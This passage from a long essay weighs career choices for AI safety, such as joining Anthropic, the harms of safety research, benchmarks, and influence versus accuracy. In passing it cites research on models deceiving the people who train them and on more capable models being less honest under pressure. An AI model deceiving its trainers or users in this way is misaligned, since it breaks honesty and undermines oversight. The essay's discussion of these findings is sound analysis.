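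*You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a different case against putting everything into one problem. Its author had spoken to a safety researcher who was fairly sure alignment would be easy. Whenever he told people this, they asked whether he was more than 99% sure and urged him to keep working because of the remaining 1%. The author agrees that 1% of something enormous is still enormous, but argues that if the researcher is right, his top priority has become about a hundred times less important and he should at least consider doing something else. On the model above, if AI safety had been 19 times as important as everything else together, a hundredfold drop would cut the share of effort it deserves from 95% to about 16%.

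A commenter answered that few informed people expect alignment to be so easy. The author accepted this and proposed spreading effort over several possibilities. This is a better argument than the one based on the hundredfold drop, because it doesn't depend on the researcher being right. If alignment may turn out to be easy, some people should prepare for that outcome. They could work on keeping AI systems secure, on how society should use them, or on preventing cruelty to any that are conscious. The post makes a good case for looking beyond technical alignment, but its case for leaving AI altogether is weaker, because all of this work still concerns AI.

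None of these arguments shows that anybody has a duty to change careers. MacAskill says he is ranking careers by how much good they do, not saying which ones people are obliged to choose. Those who want 95% of longtermists to work on AI accept that people may decline for personal reasons. A nurse who reads these arguments and stays in nursing hasn't broken any obligation they establish. If she wants to switch anyway, replaceability matters for the job she leaves as well as the one she takes, because her patients may have one nurse fewer if the hospital can't fill its vacancies.

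## Joining an AI company to make it safer

Many of the best-equipped safety jobs are at the companies that train the most capable models. Someone like Clara, who wants to make AI less dangerous, may get her best offer from an employer she thinks is adding to the danger.

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, published in November 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained why he had accepted a job at Anthropic. He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving, where he led a team that studied how dangerous AI might be. At Anthropic he was going to help design the character of its model, Claude, and the model spec, which sets out how Claude should behave.

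He thinks there is a double-digit percentage chance that the technology Anthropic and its rivals are building will destroy humanity's future. He also thinks no company has an adequate plan for superintelligence. The best plan he knows of is to get lucky or to have weaker AI systems solve the problem in time. He doesn't think the medical and economic benefits justify the risk at present. He says the only viable reason to build superintelligence now is that somebody else may build it anyway, and that a wiser world would forbid all companies to try.

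One objection to Carlsmith's particular job is that better instructions won't help much if the main danger comes from models that disobey them. He has some sympathy with this, but he thinks a model could also cause a catastrophe by obeying, as King Midas suffered from getting exactly what he asked for. He also thinks that what the instructions say may affect how reliably models follow them. Another reason he gives for taking the job is that he wanted to see frontier development up close after years of writing about it from a distance.

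### Six objections to joining

The most basic objection is that Anthropic does more harm than good, because it intensifies the race and brings dangerous AI sooner. Carlsmith thinks its useful actions probably outweigh this, though he is less sure than he would like to be. A company at the frontier can study alarming behaviour in the best models, publish alignment research, set standards that others copy and support regulation. He feels worse about the world when he imagines it without Anthropic, but he warns that this exercise can mislead, since Anthropic's staff would be doing something else, perhaps safety work elsewhere. He is also wary of counting on Anthropic to do the right thing at crippling commercial cost. This doubt removes a good part of the expected benefit, because the most valuable actions, such as dropping out of the race, are also the most expensive. One reader asked whether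 investors wouldn't simply replace Dario Amodei if he tried to drop out.

A second objection is that people should work on restraining AI companies, and can do this better from outside because the companies have strong incentives to resist restraint. Carlsmith strongly supports a coordinated, enforceable halt until people understand superintelligence much better. But he thinks a halt would mostly give people time to learn how to make AI safe, so he wants people working on that too. He adds that insiders can help with restraint, for example by sharing evidence of danger. A commenter objected that he had ignored an obvious alternative, becoming a lobbyist or diplomat and working for an international treaty. The essay doesn't answer this, because Carlsmith chose not to explain how he had compared his own options.

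Carlsmith concedes the most on the concentration of talent. So many safety researchers already work at Anthropic that they may come to think alike, hesitate to criticise the company and leave governments and non-profits short of staff. He accepts that he is making this worse, and his only defence is that his kind of work is notably better done at Anthropic. That is a decent defence for someone who writes Claude's model spec, but a poor one for a researcher who could do much the same work at a university.

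Carlsmith had worried that a job at Anthropic would stop him from speaking freely, so he settled the terms before he joined. The company must approve what he publishes about his work there, but he can write about anything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He recognised that social pressure could still restrain him, and said he would see serious restrictions as a strong reason to leave. The arrangement seems to have left him some freedom, since he published an essay on slowing AI down in March 2026, four months after he started.

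The job could also change what Carlsmith believes. He hopes to guard against this by keeping in touch with people who disagree with the company, and he had already published his main views, so he and others can see whether they shift. He won't promise never to be persuaded, which is reasonable, since his colleagues might be right. Money is harder to deal with. Staff who own shares in Anthropic lose money if the company puts safety ahead of profit. Carlsmith said he would arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave or see the shares fall. He later explained that he would accept shares for now, partly for what he could donate and partly for his own security and family. Being able to afford a loss makes it easier to bear, but he would still have a reason to avoid it, which refusing the shares would have removed.

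Finally, when someone well known for worrying about AI risk joins Anthropic, people may conclude that the company deserves their trust. Carlsmith wrote the essay partly to prevent this, and a long footnote goes through complaints against his new employer, though far more people will hear that he joined than will read the footnote. He thinks it was bad that Anthropic used to have secret agreements that stopped former staff from criticising it. He also finds some evidence that early investors believed it had committed not to push the frontier of AI, and says that breaking such a commitment would count against trusting its other promises.

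One reader said the essay seemed like a full justification for *not* working at Anthropic. Another replied that Carlsmith just weighs the objections differently. The second reader is right about the logic, since a person can take six objections seriously and still think a job is worth doing. But the essay would persuade more people if it described what Carlsmith might have done instead.

### Good work for a harmful employer

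Carlsmith also thinks that his job could be right even if Anthropic does more harm than good. That can happen. A doctor who treats inmates in a brutal prison, for example, may do nothing but good there. It would be different if the guards used her to find out how much more beating a prisoner could survive, because the beatings would then depend on her, even though she might still heal people.

So Clara needs to know whether her work mainly makes the company's models safer or mainly helps the company carry on. In a footnote, Carlsmith says that a new employee should expect, to a first approximation, to strengthen whatever the institution is already doing, but that the employee's own work can outweigh this. In earlier examples, an average employee of an AI company added 0.0002 percentage points to the risk of extinction, and one more safety researcher removed 0.0013. If Clara helps the company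 only as much as an average employee does, she does far more good than harm. But if her presence reassures regulators and attracts talented engineers, she may help it as much as ten average employees do. Her share of the harm would then be 0.002 points, more than the 0.0013 her research removes, and she would do better to stay away.

The footnote raises two more difficulties. The first is that a duty not to be complicit in harm might forbid taking the job even if doing so has good consequences. The second comes from decision theory. On the usual view, a person choosing between two acts should consider only what each would cause. Some philosophers think she should also consider people who reason so much like her that they will probably make the same choice, even if none of them influences the others.

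Suppose 200 safety researchers with similar views each receive an offer from the same company. If only one accepts, the company gains a researcher and its reputation hardly changes. If all 200 accept for the same reasons, the company can show that its most informed critics now work for it, and few people outside the company are left who could check its claims.

Carlsmith answers a similar argument, that it might be best if all the AI companies left the race. He replies that some would continue whatever anyone else did, so Anthropic can't treat its own choice as a choice for all of them. This reply is less helpful for safety researchers, who often share an outlook and read the same essays, and so are likely to make the same choice. The best policy for them may be that a few join and the rest stay outside, in which case each person who joins needs a reason to be among the few. Carlsmith has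 one, because Anthropic is the only place where he could help write Claude's model spec.

He relies on a fairly strong intuition that some people he knows at AI companies, including Evan Hubinger, are right to be there, and he doesn't work through either difficulty. His intuition may be correct, but people tend to judge their friends' careers kindly.

### The case that safety researchers do net harm

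In a forum post from around February 2024, *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, Remmelt argues against the kind of job Clara wants. The post gives four reasons for thinking that safety researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do harm on average.

- Other engineers are making AI systems more complex and better connected, faster than anyone can find general ways to contain them.
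- Safety techniques help the company build more useful products, and research into dangerous abilities can give colleagues ideas for creating them.
- Managers under competitive pressure can move a safety researcher to other work, and dismiss anyone who refuses. Long hours among people with the same employer also make it harder to think clearly about safety.
- A company that looks serious about safety finds it easier to recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and sell its products.

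If the first reason is correct, it counts against most technical safety research, including research at universities. The last reason is the most relevant to working inside a company. A safety team can improve how safe a company looks more than how safe it is, and politicians reassured by the team may put off passing a law that would have done more for safety.

Remmelt was also annoyed with 80,000 Hours for advertising jobs at these companies. 80,000 Hours described the jobs on its board as handpicked to help with the world's most pressing problems, but some of them, such as IT support and product engineering, had little to do with safety. A staff member named Benjamin replied that the organisation disagreed with Remmelt about safety research. He said it also thought that even a non-safety job at such a company could be the best career step for some readers, for reasons it had explained in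 an article. Remmelt asked how many applicants had read the article before clicking through to the job, and Benjamin didn't answer in that discussion. It's a good question, because a warning on another page doesn't protect people who never see it.

Another commenter made the replaceability argument and said the company would get its good publicity anyway. The commenter added that an organisation's beliefs depend on who works there, so it is safer to have people inside who keep saying that the technology could kill everyone. Remmelt thought this looked too narrowly at one person's decision, because if 80,000 Hours and similar groups stopped recommending these jobs, a whole community would notice that they now considered the companies harmful. The two arguments are compatible, since it might achieve nothing for Clara to turn down the job but achieve a lot for the organisation that advises people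 like her to stop recommending such jobs. A careers adviser may therefore have reason to be stricter than its readers.

### How safety research can speed up capabilities

Remmelt's second reason would apply even at a company with perfect intentions. Training on human ratings, Matuschak's example, probably sped up the whole field, because models that follow instructions are easier to sell and the revenue pays for the next model. Safety research can also make a company willing to release a model it would otherwise have held back. And tools for understanding a model's inner workings might help engineers build a better one.

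Speed matters partly because it takes time away from everyone else working on safety. *Against racing to AGI* points out that if companies reach each level of capability twice as fast, researchers have only half as long to use the AI systems at that level before stronger ones replace them. (*Against racing to AGI* (2025) is a critique of the view that one side should hurry to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, before its rivals.)

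As a rough estimate, if a new safety technique brings dangerous AI forward by one week, each of about 1,100 full-time safety workers loses a week. That is 21 years of work in total, so the technique has to do more for safety than an average safety worker does in 21 years. But very little research has so large an effect. If 10,000 capabilities workers contribute equally to progress, each brings AI forward by a ten-thousandth of a year for each year worked, so the safety field loses 0.11 years of work. On these figures, Clara could speed up AI as much as a full-time capabilities worker does and still add nine times as much safety work as the field lost because of her. She should worry mainly about the rare discovery that changes the whole industry, and about safety work that delays regulation.

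The calculation leaves out the time that governments and the public lose, which could matter more. But 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) notes that slower progress now might lead to faster and more dangerous progress later, because computing power would keep accumulating. Carlsmith thinks some people in AI safety have been too careful to avoid speeding up capabilities, though he sees arguments on both sides.

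*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) warns of another side effect, that techniques for controlling a model's behaviour in fine detail could help malicious users as well as responsible ones. It recommends that alignment papers include a short assessment of this danger.

### What the benchmarks measure

A way to tell safety research from capabilities research would be useful. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to provide part of one in *Safetywashing*. They suspected that many AI safety benchmarks, or standard tests, measured general ability instead. If so, a company could train a bigger model and advertise its higher score as progress on safety.

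They started with the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning. They combined these into a single capabilities score for each model, using the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most, which accounted for about 71% of the variation. Then they checked how closely the ranking of models by capability matched their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are the same, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

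| What a high score shows | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Understands long passages (used in research on supervising AI) | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Recognises everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoids common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Gives answers of the kind people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Treats groups equally in decisions such as loans | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
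| Resists prompts written to defeat its safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

About half the benchmarks correlated closely with capability. Ren and colleagues concluded that researchers should focus on problems that bigger models won't solve by themselves, and Clara could sensibly use this advice to choose a project. But the study doesn't show that safety research makes AI more capable. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with reading ability because older children have bigger feet and read better, but teaching a child to read won't make her feet grow. Similarly, a researcher might improve a model's ethics score without making it any better at mathematics.

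Later studies have found more mixed results. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measured honesty separately from knowledge by asking each model a neutral question to find out what it believed, then pressuring it to state something else. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 87.3%) but less honest (−59.9%).

Findings conflict on whether more capable AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of just answering questions, are safer. *PropensityBench* (2025) found almost no relation between capability and safety, while *LPS-Bench* (2026) found that more capable models acted more safely. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) points to several other benchmarks on which more capable models behaved less safely.

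Small samples may explain some of this. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared two agent-safety benchmarks on seven models and found a correlation of −0.64, meaning that models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. The choice of measure also mattered. On a benchmark that tests whether models can spot unsafe behaviour, accuracy across safe and unsafe cases had a correlation of 0.71 with scores on a general knowledge test. For accuracy on the safe cases alone, the correlation was 0.16.

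This makes correlations a shaky basis for deciding which safety work to fund. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a fund that would pay only for projects whose measured correlation with capability falls below a limit. Better protection against jailbreaks might easily pass this test and still allow a company to release a model it would otherwise have kept back. Clara would learn more by asking what the company will do with her results.

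### Advice from 80,000 Hours

Before taking a position of its own, 80,000 Hours asked 22 people it considered well informed whether someone worried about AI should take a job that advances capabilities. Eleven replied, and its *Anonymous advice* page prints their answers in full. The page has no date, but one respondent refers to GPT-4 as a future model, so they wrote before its release in March 2023.

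By a rough count, five of the eleven leaned towards accepting such jobs in many cases, four leaned against, and two said it depended too much on the details. One supporter argued that a single person adds almost nothing to a field that had about 6,000 authors at its main conference in 2021, and could do much more good by influencing colleagues. Another would accept the job if it improved trust between the leading companies, because they might then agree to stop reckless newcomers. One opponent thought it unacceptable to publish capabilities advances or generate excitement about them while nobody had a plan for survival. The arguments are more useful than the count, since 80,000 Hours chose whom to ask and half of them didn't reply. The companies were also much smaller and less commercial then.

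80,000 Hours' own recommendation is "it's complicated". It published the review in June 2023 and last revised it substantially in August 2024, after several safety staff had resigned from OpenAI. It thinks some jobs at frontier companies are among the best anywhere for reducing the risk, such as those in safety research, some areas of governance, planning the safe release of models, and security. It advises readers to avoid most other jobs there, from training bigger models to marketing and human resources, unless they trust the company's leaders enough to feel "awesome" about helping it succeed. This sounds stricter than Benjamin's reply to Remmelt.

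Some people take a harmful job for a few years to learn skills they can later use for safety. 80,000 Hours is wary of this plan because this reasoning could justify almost anything, but it doesn't rule the plan out. It suggests trying to learn the same skills elsewhere first.

80,000 Hours discloses that it has a connection to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded 80,000 Hours' largest funder, Coefficient Giving, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Carlsmith also used to work at Coefficient Giving. These ties are a reason to seek a second opinion from someone without them, though they don't make the advice wrong, and the review criticises AI companies freely.

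### A one-in-four chance of a terrible mistake

Carlsmith's work is at least meant to make Claude safer. A researcher at Anthropic has defended the bolder choice of working on capabilities there. The researcher thinks this work reduces the risk of extinction overall, but sees about a 25% chance that it is a horrible mistake and immensely harmful. They also think capabilities work at other AI companies is probably quite bad for the world, so the defence depends on Anthropic being better than its rivals.

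Suppose that the job reduces the risk of extinction by *b* if the researcher is right and increases it by *h* if not. Then

expected reduction in risk = 0.75 × b − 0.25 × h

The job is worth taking on these terms only if the harm from being wrong is less than three times the benefit of being right. The table assumes that 8.2 billion people are alive and that *b* is 0.001 percentage points. The sizes are invented.

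| Increase in risk if the job is a mistake | Expected change in risk | Expected lives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 points | −0.0005 points | 41,000 saved |
| 0.003 points | none | none |
| 0.005 points | +0.0005 points | 41,000 lost |

Saying that joining is "75% likely to be good" doesn't show that it's worth the risk. Someone who calls the possible harm immense also needs to explain why the possible benefit is at least a third as large.

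A duty not to harm seems to make the gamble harder to defend. If causing harm is five times as bad as failing to prevent it, the gamble fails even in the first row, because 5 × 0.25 × 0.001 is more than 0.75 × 0.001. But this weighting may be too strict. It would rule out a vaccine that kills one person in a million and saves three, though anybody offered that vaccine would be wise to accept.

The researcher's work differs from the vaccine because patients can refuse a vaccine, and independent regulators check its maker's figures. The researcher has decided for everybody, using a personal estimate, while drawing a salary from the company whose value is in question. The duty might still permit the gamble if the expected benefit were large and nothing safer would do nearly as much good, but often a safer option would. Suppose the same person could join a non-profit that tests models for dangerous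 abilities, and reduce the risk by 0.0004 points with almost no chance of serious harm. Even in the best row of the table, the Anthropic job is better by only 0.0001 points. It seems worth giving up that difference to avoid a one-in-four chance of doing immense harm.

Being willing to leave can change the result. Suppose the job lasts five years and any harm builds up evenly. If the researcher would recognise a mistake after one year and resign, the harm in the last row falls from 0.005 points to 0.001, and an expected loss of 41,000 lives becomes an expected gain of 41,000. This works only if the harm comes gradually, since resigning can't undo a breakthrough made in the first month. The researcher also has to notice the mistake. One expert in 80,000 Hours' survey described how someone might miss it. The person joins a company to learn, makes friends there, comes to admire the systems they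 build, and ends up agreeing that the danger is overblown, without ever hearing an argument that would have convinced them at the start.

### When each side would accept such a job

Supporters mostly attach conditions to the job and the person. Carlsmith would leave if he couldn't write freely or decided that joining had been a mistake, though he thinks he is more likely to leave for better work elsewhere. 80,000 Hours wants people to have a good understanding of the risks before they start, keep friends outside the company, save enough money to quit, and watch for changes in their duties. It has heard of companies encouraging applicants for safety jobs to try other roles instead. It also advises against taking a job mainly to change the company's culture.

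Opponents care more about the company. Remmelt sees little use in safety research at any of the three leading companies, but thinks an insider could do good by revealing evidence that helps outsiders restrict them. One sceptic in the survey would accept capabilities research by a team that focuses on alignment, keeps its discoveries private, and can recognise an unsafe system and refuse to deploy it. Another would work only for a company that stays behind the frontier and publishes nothing that could help others advance it.

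Clara can find out whether a company has kept its earlier safety promises when they cost money. It's harder to check whether it would refuse to deploy a profitable model, since it may never have faced that choice. She can also ask who could move her to other work, whether she could publish a result that embarrassed the company, and what happened to the last person who tried. If the company won't tell her before she signs, she should probably take the job at the non-profit.

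## Whether true beliefs matter without influence

At the non-profit, Clara might work out exactly how a new model will go wrong and write it up, but change nothing because nobody with the power to delay the model reads it. Meanwhile, a lobbyist with a much vaguer idea of the danger might have dinner with a senator. Clara's better understanding can seem worthless until she has some influence, meaning a chance that her view changes a decision that matters.

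### The influence argument

The reasoning has four steps.

1. Beliefs about AI risk matter for what they change.
2. They change outcomes only through decisions.
3. Few people make or sway those decisions.
4. So an accurate belief without influence is worth little.

People in AI safety tend to assume this rather than argue for it. Parts of it are common, but it is hard to find anyone who defends all four steps together. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* is a forum post about whether to stop the race to superintelligence or try to make it go well. One commenter there wanted people to admit that most of the relevant power belongs to those who sincerely hold neither position. That supports step 3, but the commenter was complaining about insincerity and didn't conclude that everyone else's beliefs are worth little.

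The argument supports only a weak reading of step 4, on which a safety worker's true beliefs have little practical value unless she has influence. On this reading, a person who wants to reduce the risk should usually try to be heard before refining her views further. The argument doesn't support the stronger claim that true beliefs have no value without influence. Even if few people sway the big decisions, everyone else may still have a small chance of doing so, and step 1 doesn't claim that beliefs matter *only* for what they change.

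### Multiplying influence by accuracy

Suppose a decision has a right answer and a wrong one. Getting it right gains S, the stakes, and getting it wrong loses S. Let i be the chance that a person's view settles the decision, and a the chance that the view is right. Then

value = i × (a × S − (1 − a) × S) = i·(2a − 1)·S

The table compares Clara with two lobbyists. The numbers are invented.

| Person | Chance of being right (a) | Chance of settling the decision (i) | Value |
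|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.0008S |
| Lobbyist who is right slightly more often than not | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.01S |
| Lobbyist who is wrong slightly more often than not | 0.4 | 0.05 | −0.01S |

The first lobbyist's view is worth 12.5 times as much as Clara's, although she is right far more often. The second does as much harm as the first does good, and would do less with worse contacts. So influence sets the size of the effect and accuracy sets its sign. (Accuracy affects the size too, since a view that is right only 51% of the time is worth almost nothing however many people act on it.)

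Because accuracy and influence multiply, influence also matters only insofar as the person who has it is right. Someone who is right half the time contributes nothing, even if the president takes every call. On this model, Clara has more reason to work on her influence than on her judgement, since doubling her influence would add 0.0008S to her value and perfect judgement would add just 0.0002S. The first lobbyist would gain much more from better judgement. If Clara could brief him so well that he became as accurate as she is, his value would rise from 0.01S to 0.04S. That gain of 0.03S is nearly 40 times what her view is worth when she acts alone.

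The formula assumes that without the person's view the decision would be a coin toss. If officials would get it right with chance b anyway, the value becomes 2i(a − b)S, so an adviser who is right more often than not may still make things worse. If b is 0.7, for example, Clara's value falls by half, to 0.0004S, and the first lobbyist now does harm because he replaces a judgement that was better than his own. The earlier point about replaceability therefore applies to opinions too.

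A value that is small by comparison can also be large in absolute terms. If S is one percentage point of extinction risk, or 82 million expected lives, then Clara's 0.0008S is about 66,000 lives. If her chance of settling the decision were one in a million, the value would still be about 66 lives. The weak reading therefore compares Clara with people who have more influence, and it gives her no reason to stop caring whether she is right.

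### Segerie on political will

In 2026, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French think tank CeSIA, argued in detail for something like step 3. He says people in the field already know of many useful safety measures, and the main obstacle is a lack of political will. He cites ratings by SaferAI, an organisation that grades AI companies on how they manage risk. The top scorer, Anthropic, got 35%, but a company that copied the best practice of every rival would have got 59%. He also quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who thinks about 40 measures, none very hard, would probably remove much of the danger of misaligned AI if companies had the time and will to adopt them.

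Segerie thinks political will depends on the beliefs of some 100 to 1,000 people who set, enforce and explain policy, including some inside AI companies. In his experience, most of them have never had a conversation about whether AI could escape human control, so they haven't considered and rejected the idea. About 40 members of the US Congress, or 7%, had publicly discussed loss of control or human-level AI, and he counted roughly three whose understanding went much further. Of 1,534 submissions to a United Nations dialogue on governing AI, fewer than 1% raised extinction or anything comparable. Yet American AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate, and Segerie would like at least as many advocates as researchers.

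To show what political will could achieve, Segerie uses estimates by another safety researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, of the chance that AI takes over. Segerie first reported a 45% chance if the world keeps making as little effort as it does now, and a 7% chance under a strong, enforced international agreement. After Greenblatt replied that he now expected a smaller benefit, Segerie raised the second figure to 19%. The remaining drop of 26 percentage points, divided equally among 1,000 decision makers, is 0.026 points each, or 20 times what one more safety researcher achieved in an earlier example. This comparison is very rough because an agreement needs many of those people at once, so persuading a single one may achieve nothing.

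One commenter doubted that existing best practices are good enough. Segerie answered that he doesn't expect them to make superintelligence safe, but that companies would have to apply them to find out where they fail. Another reader pointed out that Shlegeris was talking about AI of roughly human ability. If so, a delay would be the only adequate measure available to politicians who wanted to make superintelligence safe. Segerie thinks this makes political will even more important, because it gains time. But that time is useful only if somebody does the research, so for the most dangerous systems he has shown that advocacy is necessary, but he hasn't ruled out that research is a bottleneck too.

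The policy writer Dean Ball fears that governments will act too early and get stuck with bad rules. Segerie traces their disagreement to Ball's lower estimate of the chance of catastrophe. That doesn't fully answer Ball's worry about whether the rules will be right, because in the model, raising S makes a wrong decision worse as well as a right one better. Ball also reported, after an AI summit in Delhi, that officials had heard of human-level AI and dismissed it, partly because they associated the idea with American power. Segerie replies that officials need to hear about it from people independent of American companies. Richard Ngo, who writes about AI strategy, worries that raising the alarm without concrete proposals can inspire people to found new AI companies. Segerie accepts that this has happened but thinks there are now plenty of proposals.

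He also discloses that his think tank does the kind of work he wants people to fund, which is a reason to discount his view of how neglected that work is. However, his evidence on persuasion does not make his own profession look effective. In one study, ten-minute doorstep conversations, among the most effective methods known, shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. He concludes that a single meeting with a busy official achieves almost nothing, and that officials need to hear the same thing repeatedly from independent people. If that is right, influence is less concentrated than it looks, because when an adviser convinces a minister, those who made the same case earlier deserve some of the credit.

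### Clifford's shipowner

Step 1 assumes that we should judge beliefs by what they change. W. K. Clifford, an English mathematician and philosopher, disagreed in his essay "The Ethics of Belief" (1877). He imagines a shipowner about to send emigrants to sea in an old ship that has often needed repairs. The owner has doubts about the ship, but he talks himself out of them and watches it leave without worry. When it sinks, he collects the insurance. Clifford holds him guilty of the passengers' deaths, because he had no right to believe the ship was sound on the evidence he had. Clifford then changes the story so that the ship arrives safely, and says the owner is just as guilty, because his guilt depends on how he came by his belief.

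The shipowner resembles the head of an AI company more than he resembles Clara, since he decides whether the ship sails. But Clifford extends the duty to people with no power. A villager talking in the alehouse can help keep a superstition alive, and a mother can pass one on to her children. Anyone who believes things carelessly also makes a habit of it and makes other people careless. These are good points, but they are about the effects of beliefs. They leave step 1 unchallenged and count against the claim that few people have influence. Only Clifford's case of the ship that arrives safely tests whether a belief can be wrong when it does no harm.

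Even if Clifford is right about that case, his duty concerns evidence rather than truth. People can fulfil it and still be mistaken, and they violate it by guessing even if they guess correctly. So he gives Clara a reason to keep checking her views on AI when nobody is listening, but he doesn't show that being right is valuable in itself. The philosopher William James replied in "The Will to Believe" (1896) that we sometimes have to choose before we have enough evidence. That is true of AI, but we can act on a 10% chance of disaster without persuading ourselves that it is higher.

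Most of us would still rather understand our situation than be happily mistaken about it, even if we could do nothing with the knowledge. A patient with an incurable illness may want to know the diagnosis. If that preference is reasonable, the strong reading is false, because a true belief can be worth having for its own sake. The weak reading survives, since it is only about practical value. (Westover's ranking of true beliefs above false ones belongs with the weak reading, because he expects true beliefs to change what people do.)

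### Uses for a belief that nobody asks about

Clara has little influence over Congress but almost complete influence over her own career. If joining an AI company would help it as much as ten average employees do, then on the earlier figures she would raise the risk by a net 0.0007 percentage points, or about 57,000 expected lives lost. If she sees this, she stays away, and she doesn't have to persuade anyone else. Her view then saves roughly as many expected lives as the 66,000 it saved when she had one chance in a thousand of settling a much larger decision.

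Other people notice personal choices too. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. Once a few candidates have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. The candidates have this influence without holding a board seat anywhere. The approach works best when they are sincere. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the effect but points out that candidates who want to fit in may exaggerate how much they care, which would give rivals a false impression.

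A belief may also become useful later. *Our current big stupid*, a forum post, describes a possible moment when 40% of people realise that AI could take over, perhaps because another 1% of the population is losing its jobs every month, and criticises AI safety for having hardly planned for this. Suppose there is a 10% chance of such a crisis, and that Clara's chance of settling a decision would then rise from 0.001 to 0.05 because officials would look for people who had seen it coming. Her average influence is 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0059, and the value of her view rises from 0.0008S to 0.0047S. Most of that value depends on Clara thinking the issue through beforehand, since nobody would have time to start from scratch during the crisis.

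Segerie doubts that a crisis will persuade anyone by itself. Many safety researchers had expected work on AI to stop as soon as a model deceived the people training it. When Anthropic published evidence of roughly that, experts were debating within days whether it counted. Following the campaigner Holly Elmore, Segerie argues that an event changes people's minds only if they already believe such an event would be a warning sign. So what powerless people believe today helps determine whether anyone treats a future accident as a crisis.

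All this takes time, and there may not be much left. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, argues that in a substantial share of scenarios, avoiding catastrophe requires a pause or a drastic slowdown within six to twelve months. He thinks most nontechnical safety workers are on projects that would produce results too late, and should lobby AI companies or the state of California instead. If he is right, a belief that takes five years to spread is much less useful. But he also recommends lobbying the federal government if a major incident happens, and that plan depends on people who have already formed their views by then.

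A belief can also be common and still have no effect because each person who holds it feels alone. Imagine ten engineers who all think their company's next model is too dangerous. The first will object whatever the others do, the second will object if one other person does, the third if two others do, and so on up to the tenth. All ten end up objecting. If the second engineer instead thinks the model is safe, nobody is left who needs only one other objector, so only the first engineer objects. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described this pattern in 1978, using a riot as his example. The second engineer's belief determines whether one person objects or ten do, even though none of them could have stopped the model alone.

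Public statements help because they create common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. So many employees of frontier companies signed the July statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that a worried engineer no longer has to guess whether colleagues agree that the world may need to slow down. It is unclear how much the statement changed. Two months later, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, but the first reason he gave was how fast AI had been advancing since the summer.

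### What seeking influence does to beliefs

The weak reading seems to imply that Clara should gain influence, perhaps by joining the company after all. Suppose this would raise her chance of settling a decision from 0.001 to 0.05, but years among people who disagree with her would make her less accurate. If a is her new accuracy, she would break even when 0.05 × (2a − 1) = 0.0008, or a = 0.508. So her accuracy could fall almost to chance and she would still do more good than before.

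This is less encouraging than it sounds. If her accuracy fell to 40%, the harm she did would be 12.5 times the good she used to do, and she would probably not notice, because she would be using the same faulty judgement to check itself. The break-even point also rises if her new colleagues have good judgement. If they would be right 60% of the time without her, she has to be right more than 60.6% of the time.

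People could lose their accuracy in several ways. A commenter on *Plan 1 and Plan 2* lists bad reasons someone might have for working on racing safely, including wanting money, wanting to be important, wanting some control over what is happening and being annoyed with critics. The commenter suspects that feeling important and in control matters more than money. The post also describes "belief osmosis", in which sincere people gradually adopt the views of colleagues who are rationalising their ambitions. Clara would find it hard to guard against this by refusing bonuses.

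Someone can also keep accurate beliefs and stop passing them on. Segerie tells of about ten civil-society groups that prepared a joint submission to an international consultation on AI. Most of them had already signed a public call for red lines on the technology. But the submission named no specific risk, because the groups feared that officials would stop reading if they disagreed with one. CeSIA hesitated for two weeks and then sent its own version. The groups' caution may have been sensible for a first approach, but they gained a hearing for a view milder than the one they held. (Whether people have a duty to state such beliefs in public is a separate question.)

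Companies can make the same bargain. *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* quotes Oliver Habryka's fear that Anthropic's plan was essentially to do a lot of capabilities research to earn "a seat at the table", and then be more careful than everybody else. Habryka didn't think the plan was doomed, but it relied on trusting Anthropic's leaders, and he felt he could judge their character barely better than he could judge the character of the people who had run FTX.

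The blogger Scott Alexander has defended keeping a similar plan available, in which the more careful companies build dangerous AI as fast as they can and then use their lead to make it safe. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin replies that this is almost identical in practice to the plans of people who openly want to dominate the world with AI. (SURA stands for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", the policy Alexander was attacking.) Both sides reason that they should build it first because they are the good guys. Nearly everyone believes they are the good guys, so the belief is very weak evidence that it is true.

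The bargain also fails if the influence arrives too late or doesn't last. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, agrees that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy, but expects Anthropic to have less than a month's lead to spend on safety when it matters. As a precaution, Carlsmith published his views before joining the company, which lets outsiders see whether his beliefs change. This precaution wouldn't help with a leader whose beliefs were convenient from the start.

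### How much influence buys at the top

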